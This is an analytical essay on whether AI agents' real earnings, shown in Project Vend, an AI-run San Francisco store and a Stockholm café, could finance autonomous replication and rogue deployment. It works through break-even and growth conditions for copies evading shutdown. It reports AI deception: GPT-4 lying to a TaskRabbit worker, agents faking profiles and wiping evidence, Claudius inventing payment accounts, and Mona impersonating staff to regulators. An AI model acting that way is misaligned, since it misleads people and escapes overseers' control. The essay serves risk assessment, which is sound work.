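# What AI Agents' Real-World Earnings Imply for Autonomous Replication Scenarios

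## What autonomous replication scenarios assume about money

In autonomous replication, an AI agent keeps itself running and sets up more working copies of itself without human help. Researchers have tested language models for this ability since at least 2023. In the usual version of the scenario, the agent has to pay its own way, because the computers that run a large language model cost money to rent. Since 2025, companies and researchers have given agents real money and told them to run shops, trade or cover their own costs, with weak or mixed results. In an early case, *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that this shopkeeper "lost money over time", which raises doubt about whether an agent could earn enough to keep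 itself running.

Anthropic wrote that an AI able to improve itself and earn money without human intervention would be "a striking new actor in ...", and that more capable systems might one day have reason to acquire resources with no human watching.

An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions so it can browse the web, run code, send messages and spend money. A field experiment, such as the office shop, tests an agent with real customers, markets or money rather than in a simulation.

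A rogue agent is one that acts outside the control and against the wishes of those responsible for it. People also use the word more loosely. Fortune (2026) quotes one objector who said of an incident with Anthropic's agents that they "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The same article reports a finding that fits the definition better. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence.

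A replicating agent could be rogue, or somebody could launch it on purpose and leave it to run unsupervised. The running costs would be much the same, but the deliberately launched agent probably starts with a sponsor, meaning a person who knowingly or unknowingly pays an agent's costs. A rogue agent may have to get its first money alone while hiding from the people looking for it.

### The scenario as a chain

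In an autonomous replication scenario, an agent escapes its developer's control, or somebody starts one from an open-weight model (a model whose parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it). The agent obtains money or computing power and installs a copy of itself on another machine. The copies then have to keep running despite ordinary faults and efforts by hosting companies and authorities to shut them down.

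Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute drew up a matching list of needs for *RepliBench*, a set of tests of replication skills. They used fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method, to work backward from replication to what an agent would have to be able to do. They identified four needs, each of which involves money in a different way.

1. *Obtaining model weights.* The weights are the model's parameters, the file without which there is nothing to run. An agent built on a closed model has to copy them out of a guarded system, which takes skill far more than money. With an open-weight model the problem disappears, since anyone can download the file.
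2. *Replicating onto compute.* Each copy needs a machine with suitable chips, and unless somebody else is paying, that means rent. It also means a copying cost, the one-off cost of setting up another working copy.
3. *Obtaining resources.* The institute defines this as acquiring "the money or compute needed to run new copies". Income belongs here. So does stolen computing power, which would meet the need without any revenue.
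4. *Persistence.* The agent has to keep its access to the machines and stay out of human control for extended periods. Rent keeps falling due, and for every copy that a host shuts down the agent must pay the copying cost again to get back to where it was.

Strictly, earning money is half of one of the four items, but an agent without free computing power also needs money for the second and fourth.

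The AI Security Institute tests the components separately and claims only that a model that fails at any of them likely can't replicate. A model that passed every test might still fail at the whole task. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to running a business, because the "or" in the third item makes earning only one way of meeting a need. Failing to earn rules out replication only if the agent can't use the other ways either. Some of them may be hard to use. The models that the institute tested could handle cryptocurrency transactions but failed its simulated identity check, so they would have had trouble using ordinary banks without a human's help.

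An agent can also be copied more cheaply, without stealing model weights or renting chips to run them. Its scaffold can buy model calls over the internet and pay by use, as most commercial software does. Copying the agent then only requires moving some code, stored notes and a few passwords or keys to a new server. However, the company selling the model calls becomes another party that can cut the agent off, and every step the agent takes adds to its bill.

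### Early tests

The first well-documented test used this cheaper kind of copy with GPT-4, now an old model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, to test whether it could replicate and acquire resources on its own. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account for buying model calls, could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

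The tests found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication. The testers called the experiments preliminary because they had no access to the final version of the model and could not fine-tune it (train it further for the task). In one well-known episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. For an argument about money, the hiring matters more than the lie, because an agent with a little cash can buy its way past some barriers that its software can't handle.

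Evaluators that year also defined "autonomous replication and adaptation". This early definition began with making money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime". It also included using money or other resources to get more computing power, installing the model's own weights and scaffold on new systems and improving them, and recognising when a strategy had failed and trying another.

The 2023 result is almost no evidence of what current models can do. A much newer assessment comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave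 the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

Money plays hardly any part in that finding because a rogue deployment that stays on its developer's machines runs at the developer's expense, without the developer knowing. The agent needs an income or a new victim only once it leaves or somebody notices the load on the servers.

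### Why a wallet is not enough

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how an agent might live on its own income. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources it needs to operate, without ongoing human involvement in sustaining it. They think such systems are possible in the near term and describe four levels of independence leading to them.

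A level 1 agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. The sponsor can easily stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials.

An agent reaches Level 2 when it holds and spends its own funds and breaks even, meaning that its expected revenue covers its full operating cost (model calls or rented chips, servers, tools, fees and failed attempts).

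At level 3 the agent can also rent new machines, pass its keys, operating rules and memory to a fresh instance, and resume work there, so losing one machine no longer ends its operation. Qu and colleagues use the term "lineage" from this level on, because the line of copies survives rather than any particular copy.

Level 4 adds self-modification. The agent changes its strategies, tools and code as platforms alter their rules and old sources of profit disappear, and it tests each change before relying on it.

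Intuitions about money go wrong in the gap between levels 2 and 3. Whoever holds a cryptocurrency wallet's secret key controls the funds, so an agent with a wallet needs no bank or proof of identity, and nobody can disable the wallet at the level of the underlying protocol. But the agent runs on somebody else's server. If the hosting company stops that server, or a platform closes an account that depended on a verified identity, the agent halts, however large its balance, and nothing is left running to spend the money.

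An agent can survive a shutdown if it already has a copy running elsewhere, but copies cost money. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that first saves a replication budget beyond its running costs, then rents a second machine and deploys itself there. This only helps if new working copies come online faster than hosts and authorities remove old ones. An agent that only breaks even stays at level 2 for as long as its host tolerates it.

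An agent need not climb this ladder in order. With stolen or donated computing power, it could have copies on many machines before it earned any money, and its results as a shopkeeper would then be irrelevant. The ladder describes the route through paid work, honest or not, which is the route that field experiments can test.

The other doubt concerns which agents the analysis covers. The agents that Qu and colleagues analyse pursue goals set by a developer, such as sustained revenue, and do not rewrite them. Somebody wants these agents to exist and may expect a return. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which copies share a wallet with the developer or pass on part of their surplus as a kind of tax, and they expect these to appear earlier than fully independent wallets. Both arrangements could limit growth, because the tax reduces the money available for further copies and a shared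 wallet lets the developer stop the whole lineage by withdrawing the funds. A rogue agent would not owe anyone a share of its earnings, but it would also have nobody to open its first account.

### Earning something, covering costs, financing growth

People tend to conflate three claims about AI agents and money, each stronger than the last: that an agent can earn something, that it can cover its operating costs, and that it can finance growth. They often cite evidence for the first as if it established the third.

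Showing that an agent can earn some money is easy. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that generated and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned approximately $200 within a week. Even if that figure is accurate, it is revenue, and they don't give the agent's costs.

Qu and colleagues mention elsewhere that MiniMax, a model developer, reports an operating cost of about one dollar an hour for one of its systems under certain configurations. Running around the clock at that rate would cost $168 a week, leaving the blogging agent $32 of its $200 weekly revenue. At two dollars an hour, it would lose $136 a week. Neither result is reliable, because the revenue figure comes from one person's social media post and the cost figure from the vendor itself, and the hourly cost may leave out servers, fees and failed attempts. Still, the calculation shows how little can be concluded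 from revenue alone. Qu and colleagues list the lack of comprehensive benchmarks that measure revenue and operating cost together among the main obstacles to judging whether agents can support themselves.

Anthropic's shop falls between the two weaker claims because it had paying customers but still lost money. The instructions Anthropic published include buying stock from wholesalers and an hourly fee for human labour, but no charge for running the model. If there was no such charge, even a profit would not have shown that an agent can cover its own running costs.

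For the population of agents to grow, the surplus must also cover the cost of creating each new instance and replacing those that hosts remove. The copies need their own customers, too. A second blog-writing agent in the same niche might earn another $200 for a while, but Qu and colleagues expect profit opportunities to decay and platforms to respond.

How much this matters depends on which outcome one fears. The AI Security Institute says the possible harm ranges from a minor annoyance, like a nasty spam bot, to enabling costly cyberattacks. A single agent that only covers its own computing costs looks closer to the spam bot, unless it also does something more harmful than earning money. For copies to multiply faster than anyone can remove them, either the strongest claim about earnings must be true or the agent must get computing power without paying for it.

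Some argue that the agents' failures in the field experiments make autonomous replication scenarios less plausible, because an agent that cannot keep a small shop solvent, even with friendly customers and people to stock the shelves, has little prospect of paying for its own survival. Others, drawing on Anthropic's view that model capabilities are rising at a "breathless pace", argue that agents are improving so quickly that their recent losses are a poor guide to what they will soon be able to earn.

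## How much an agent must earn to survive and to multiply

Both arguments depend on how much an agent has to earn. At late-2026 prices, running one costs from about $4 to more than $2,000 a day, depending mostly on the model. An agent that only has to last a few weeks needs far less money than one that has to pay for copies of itself.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write break-even as an inequality. Over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, an agent pays its own way if:

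*expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries*

- *Inference* is the cost of running the model itself. The agent pays it either as rent on chips or per token (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).
- *Tools* are outside services that charge for use, such as a search service or another company's model.
- *Cloud* is the server and storage for everything else, including the scaffold and the agent's saved notes.
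- *Transaction fees* are what the agent pays to move cryptocurrency.
- *Retries* are the model calls and tool calls that the agent wastes on failed attempts.

The cost of retries is easy to underestimate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a page from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists an average cost of $2.11 per task for that Chinese model on the company's main test. An agent that sold similar tasks for $5 each would appear to make a profit of $2.89 per task. But if customers accepted only one attempt in four, it would spend $8.44 for every $5 it collected.

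Only an agent's profit after inference bears on whether it can survive. Suppose an agent resells goods for $100 a day, after paying $60 for the goods and $10 for fees and delivery. Its gross revenue is $100 and its profit before inference is $30. If the model costs $40 a day to run, the agent loses $10 a day. The five cost terms don't include stock or wages, probably because Qu and colleagues mostly have digital work in mind, so for a shop one has to subtract those from revenue first.

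Published results often leave out some costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading agents in real or simulated markets and found that 47 reported explicit transaction costs. In the other 33, a reader can't tell whether the gains would cover the trading fees, let alone the cost of running the model.

### What a day of running costs

The H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, is a convenient unit for measuring computing costs. In June 2026 the chip-rental company RunPod charged $1.99 an hour for one on its cheaper tier, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H100 PCIe rental price per hour* (2026). At that rate, one chip costs about $48 a day and eight cost about $382.

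Those figures are now too low. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, or about $71 a day for one chip and $566 for eight. Some of the gap may be because the June price was for a slightly slower version of the chip, but rents also rose during the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports a 35% rise for the H100 since January and a 160% rise for the newer H200.

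A rogue agent would probably pay more than the typical customer to rent an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two measures use different data and aren't strictly comparable, but the index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, and a new customer with no contract is likely to pay closer to the advertised price.

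An agent needs enough chips to hold its model's parameters in memory. A small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one 24-gigabyte card. On 3 December 2026, the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed such cards from $0.16 an hour, or just under $4 a day.

According to vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for serving language models, eight H100s are enough to run a much larger model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, when it is compressed to about four bits per parameter.

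The leading open-weight model of late 2026 needs more than that. Franzen (2026) wrote in October, in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would almost certainly become the top open-weight model once Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot did so on 5 November, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each.

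Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of parameters, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists eight GB300 chips as the minimum Nvidia hardware for it. EconoTimes put the price of the closely related B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November. At that price, eight would cost about $2,083 a day.

Using older chips doesn't lower the cost much. Hyperstack, a cloud company, got Kimi K3 running on 32 H100s in July for $64 an hour, or $1,536 a day. At the November price, the same 32 chips would cost about $2,266 a day.

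A smaller model may not help much either. Amazon's newer open-weight model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion parameters and takes up 626 gigabytes in its most compressed version, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves almost no room for the text the model is working on. Four B300s would have plenty of memory and cost about $1,042 a day. However, DigitalOcean, another cloud company, says that providers generally rent chips of this class singly or in eights, so the agent might have to pay for all eight.

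Buying model calls is far cheaper for a single agent. Artificial Analysis lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, with a speed of 77 tokens a second. An agent that wrote non-stop at that speed would produce about 6.7 million tokens a day, at a cost of $67. Agents also re-read their earlier steps. Suppose this one read 20 tokens for each token it wrote, all at the 90% discount for text the seller has recently processed. That would add about $27, bringing the total to roughly $93 a day.

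The table shows how long $1,000 would last an agent with no income under each arrangement. It includes only inference costs, so the money would run out somewhat sooner.

| Arrangement | Cost per day | Time that $1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model on one 24 GB card | $4 | 260 days |
| One H100 | $71 | 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro through a paid interface | $93 | 11 days |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra on eight H100s | $566 | 42 hours |
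| Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight B300s | $2,083 | 12 hours |

An agent pays about 22 times as much to run a leading model on a rented server as to use one through a paid interface, where the company providing it could cut the agent off. One server can answer many requests at once, so copies of the agent could split the rent, but about 22 of them would have to work non-stop before renting became cheaper than the paid interface. All of them would stop if the host switched off the server.

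The reseller in the earlier example, which makes $30 a day before inference costs, would make $26 a day on the small model and lose $63 a day on the paid interface. The cheapest model may not be the best choice for a rogue agent, though, because a 7-billion-parameter model would probably earn much less than a leading one, and experiments that measure earnings mostly use leading models. An agent avoids inference costs entirely only if it gets its computing power without paying.

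### Runway

Surviving for a limited time doesn't require break-even. It only requires runway, meaning how long the agent's balance lasts at its present rate of loss:

*runway = balance ÷ daily loss*

The table assumes no income, so the agent loses its whole operating cost each day. Even earnings below that cost can make its money last much longer. An agent with $1,000 and costs of $71 a day lasts 14 days if it earns nothing, 32 days if it earns $40 a day, 1,000 days if it earns $70, and indefinitely if it breaks even at $71.

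The runway matters because an agent could do some kinds of harm before its money runs out. An agent that needs two weeks to carry out a cyberattack, and starts with enough money to operate for two weeks, never has to earn anything. Evidence that agents lose money would have little bearing on that case, unless they lose it faster than their operating costs alone would suggest, for example by overpaying for things.

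### From break-even to growth

An agent that breaks even can last indefinitely if nobody interferes with it, but not if hosts and authorities are looking for it. Suppose faults, hosts or authorities shut down an average of 2% of copies each day. A copy then lasts 50 days on average, and a group whose copies only break even dies out because it has no money to replace them.

To hold its numbers steady, each copy has to save enough during its life to pay for one successor. If another working copy costs $500, a copy that lasts 50 days must clear $10 a day after all its other costs. To grow, it must clear more than that. In general, copies multiply only if:

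*daily surplus per copy ÷ copying cost > removal rate*

The inequality adds money to Qu and colleagues' condition that copying must outpace removal, on the assumption that money is what limits copying.

In a hypothetical example, each copy earns $10 a day after expenses, and a new copy costs $500. Fifty copies earn enough to buy one more each day, so the group grows by 2% a day and doubles in about 35 days if nobody removes any. If 1% of copies are removed each day, doubling takes about 70 days. At 2% the number of copies stays level, and at 3% it halves about every 69 days.

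To make a surplus of $10 a day, the agent on the $4-a-day card must take in $14. Kimi K3.1 Pro, running on its own eight B300s, must earn $2,093 against costs of $2,083, so a rent increase of half a percent would eliminate the surplus. H200 rents rose 14.7% in a single week in late November.

A copying cost of $500 could be reasonable for an agent that rents its own chips. According to a user's post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Downloading them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours, during which eight idle B300s cost about $300 to rent. Hyperstack reports that its server was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started, which adds only $12 of rent. The agent might also have to open new accounts and leave its copy some money to cover expenses until its first income arrives.

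An agent that buys model calls has no weights to download, so its copying cost could be far lower. At $50 a copy, the same $10 daily surplus would let the population grow 20% a day and double in under four days. But the seller can cut off many such copies at once, so their removal rate would probably be higher.

Failed attempts also raise the cost of copying. The benchmark *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gave agents one H100 and two hours to get a small language model running and make it as fast as they could. Of 180 runs, 65% ended with a server that passed checks for accuracy and cheating, and 10% ended with a server that didn't work. If 65% of copying attempts succeeded and each attempt cost $500, a working copy would cost about $769, and growth would fall from 2% a day to 1.3%. The 65% figure is only a rough guide, because the agents had to make the model fast as well as get it running, and newer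 models may do better.

Server tuning also affects the inference bill. In the same test, the best agent's servers ran about eight times as fast as the basic setup the researchers used for comparison, while servers tuned by a simple automated search over settings ran more than eleven times as fast. An agent that never tuned its server would pay the same rent for much less work.

### What the growth condition leaves out

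The inequality treats the surplus per copy as fixed, but the copies may compete with one another. Suppose the first copy has a surplus of $10 a day and each additional copy lowers every copy's surplus by 10 cents. With a copying cost of $500 and a removal rate of 1% a day, growth stops once the surplus falls to $5, at about 51 copies. Qu and colleagues expect agents that copy themselves cheaply to push down pay for standardised digital tasks. They raise this as a problem for human freelancers, but it would reduce the agents' income too.

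It also assumes that an agent with money can get chips, which was often false in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that providers had sold out of every type of chip they rent on demand, and that customers were keeping the chips they had despite higher prices. In such a market, an agent could have a large surplus and still not grow.

Irregular income is a more serious problem for the break-even condition, which uses *expected* (average) revenue. Suppose an agent costs $70 a day to run and has a one-in-ten chance each day of landing an $800 job. It earns $80 a day on average, which is above break-even. But if it starts with $500, that covers only seven days, and the agent has about a 48% chance of going broke before its first payment. Starting with $1,400 would cut that chance to about 12%.

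Qu and colleagues therefore have their agent keep reserves for unprofitable periods. They also argue that intermittent profits, or profits from a narrow line of work, would be enough. I find this more convincing for agents that buy model calls, since when they have no work they can stop buying and pay for little more than a cheap server. An agent with its own chips must either keep paying for them or give them up, and in a shortage it might not get them back.

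Irregular income can also help an agent, because one large windfall can replace steady profit. Qu and colleagues note that most existing agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets rely on a single source of income, typically issuing a meme coin (a cryptocurrency that trades on a joke or an internet fad). That income can arrive all at once and never recur. A windfall of $50,000 would pay to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight B300s for only 24 days, but it would cover about 18 months of non-stop use through the paid interface. It could instead pay for a hundred copies at $500 each. If those copies only broke even and 1% were removed each day, about half would still be running after 69 days.

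## Shops and a café run by AI agents

The best-known attempts to have an AI agent cover its own costs have been small shops, all involving Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Andon Labs built Project Vend with Anthropic in 2025. In April 2026 it opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each with an AI manager. The trials share much of their design, so a weakness in Andon Labs' scaffold could affect every result.

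### Project Vend's first month

The shop in Anthropic's office was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Its instructions said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

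Part of the business was staged. The tool Claudius used to email wholesalers couldn't reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Andon Labs' staff also restocked the fridge for the hourly fee. Claudius apparently paid nothing for the office space or the model it ran on.

According to Anthropic, the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost.

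Claudius also missed chances to make money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, though the six-pack sells online for $15. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and didn't change course when a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

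Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and sometimes free goods. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius then announced a plan to drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

It also made things up. For a while it told customers to send payment to an account that didn't exist. It described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and said it had signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Although the blazer got the attention, the false payment details were more dangerous to the business, because a shop that misdirects its customers' payments can fail even if its prices are right.

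Claudius did manage the more mechanical parts of the job, such as finding suppliers of unusual goods quickly, reordering stock when it ran low and taking pre-orders after a customer suggested it. Anthropic blamed many of the failures on missing tools and weak prompts, and suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to give discounts. The customers were also unusually difficult, because they were Anthropic staff who tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

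### Phase two and the newsroom test

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Claudius received software for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, reminders, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item.

Anthropic also required Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective changes.

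A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite Seymour Cash. A third agent, Clothius, was more useful. It designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, and even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier to do after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver.

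The shop expanded to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. As the phase went on, loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

It's hard to say why the shop did better. The model, tools, instructions and number of agents all changed, and Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up throughout. Customers' behaviour changed too, because staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. The trial is good evidence that a better-equipped agent can run such a shop better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models, which we would need to know to predict how future models will do in the same job.

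The profits may also be smaller than they look because, as in phase one, Anthropic doesn't list model calls among the shop's expenses. Phase two needed more of these calls because it used three agents instead of one, added research before each quote, and had a CEO agent that sometimes exchanged messages with Claudius all night about "eternal transcendence".

In one message, the CEO praised a day's revenue of $408.75 as 208% of target, which implies a target of about $197 a day. At the 50% margin the CEO demanded, meeting that target would leave about $98 a day after stock costs. Running a single agent non-stop on Kimi K3.1 Pro through a paid interface would cost about $93 a day at late-2026 prices. So the shop might have paid for one such agent, with almost nothing left for rent or labour, but probably not three. In the same message, the CEO reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against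 a target of $15,000 and got the difference wrong by $63.55.

People still did a good deal of the work. They delivered goods and filled the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a human before each purchase because it could not pay suppliers itself. They also stepped in when the agents made bad decisions. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree a fixed price for a large quantity of onions in January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that the staff had voted for a particular name for the CEO. Claudius then announced that a man called Mihir had been elected to run the company, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

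Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try Claudius in the set-ups from both phases. They manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The loss came to hundreds of dollars. Ordinary customers wouldn't put this much effort into getting free snacks, so the test is a poor guide to normal trading. It is more relevant to an agent that has to deal with strangers online, where a few determined people could do the same and nobody would replace the lost money.

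### Andon Market

By 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the leading models. It said so in the launch post for its new store, a few months after the newsroom bankruptcy, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. For a harder test it signed a three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, on a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. It put $100,000 in an account and gave an agent called Luna a debit card and the job of making a profit. The store opened on 10 April with Luna running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Luna was still using a Claude model in September.

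The lease shaped the result before Luna had sold anything. Rent over three years comes to $270,000, and the $100,000 in starting money would have covered 13 months of it, with nothing left for stock or staff. A human shopkeeper with the same budget might have turned the lease down. The founders told reporters they didn't expect the store to be lucrative (SFist, 2026).

Luna set up the shop with little trouble. It found painters and other contractors online, instructed them by phone and paid them. According to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), it made profiles on recruitment sites and posted a job description within five minutes, drew about a hundred applicants and interviewed 20 of them by video call. It hired two clerks at $22 to $24 an hour to open the shop, fill the shelves and watch for theft.

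Running the store went worse. Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day, and later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. It kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them up for sale. There were no price tags, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna for prices, which included $28 for a mug and $14 for a handful of pistachios. When an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot tried to buy an Olipop soda, Luna replied that the store didn't sell lollipops.

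In August, Luna dismissed a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and that somebody had to remind it of the rules before the dismissal.

Accounts differ on how much Luna decided alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art deals and schedule changes as decisions that no human approved first. It also describes Luna asking the "Board", people at Andon Labs, for help when a checkout tool broke. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp any decision. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the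 sales floor unattended. The clerk's account is less likely to flatter Luna than a post under its own name, but he saw the shop floor and not the ordering.

Luna couldn't legally employ the clerks, regardless of who made the decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employed them and guaranteed their pay. If Luna cancelled a shift, people at Andon Labs handled the wages, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites a Bloomberg article.

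The same Bloomberg article, published in the store's first weeks, reported that the store had lost about $13,000. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna said the store could be profitable in three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

Luna calculated that the store needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. That is enough only if the $500 is what remains after paying for the goods, because rent is about $250 a day and one clerk for eight hours costs about $184, which leaves about $66 for everything else. If the goods cost the store half their shelf price, it would have to sell $1,000 worth a day, or about 36 of the $28 mugs. When IEEE Spectrum spoke to the clerk an hour into a shift, two people had come in and neither had bought anything.

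### What the store's balance includes

By mid-September, screens in the store showed that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and SFGate reported that revenue was far below the cost of the AI's tokens. According to an August account of New York Times reporting, the store had lost $62,000. That would have left $38,000, so the two figures probably reflect different costs, unless someone added money in between.

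The September balance seems to leave out a lot of the costs. Five months of rent comes to $37,500, and two full-time clerks at $22 an hour would cost about $38,700 over 22 weeks. Together that is over $76,000, nearly twice the $40,000 that had left the account, before any spending on renovation or stock. Sales can't explain the difference, because they didn't cover the cost of the tokens.

Andon Labs must therefore have paid some of the rent, wages or tokens from another account, or added money to this one, unless the clerks worked far less than full-time. The two press figures differ by $22,000, close to three months' rent, so one may include rent that the other leaves out. The difference could equally be the AI bill. Either way, the store's full loss by September was probably more than $76,000, and the "$60,000 left" on the screen makes the business look healthier than it was.

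It's also unclear who paid for Luna's tokens. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls the store "Anthropic-backed", so the tokens may have been free or discounted. If so, an agent paying list prices would have done even worse.

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, local reporter Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing Andon Labs. In September the company began offering Pion, an agent for running other people's businesses, through a waiting list, so it benefits from press coverage even when the store loses money. The store may therefore not have been a typical business, but this gives little reason to suspect that Andon Labs exaggerated the losses, since a company selling AI managers would rather report a profit.

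### The Stockholm café

The café opened in mid-April, managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Human baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised the jobs, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers.

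Many Swedish suppliers identify customers through BankID, a digital identity that an AI can't have, which created a problem that hadn't come up in San Francisco. Vedomosti reports that instead of looking for the cheapest energy supplier, Mona signed a three-year fixed-price contract with Vattenfall, which didn't ask for BankID. The lack of an identity didn't stop the agent from getting a contract, but it raised its costs because it limited its choice of suppliers. Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

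The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in its first two weeks. By about mid-May, sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of a $21,000 budget remained. If the sales went back into the same account, Mona had spent about $21,700 to bring in $5,700. Andon Labs' staff hoped that one-off set-up costs explained much of the spending.

Some of Mona's spending was wasteful. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' own post, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they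 called the "Hall of Shame".

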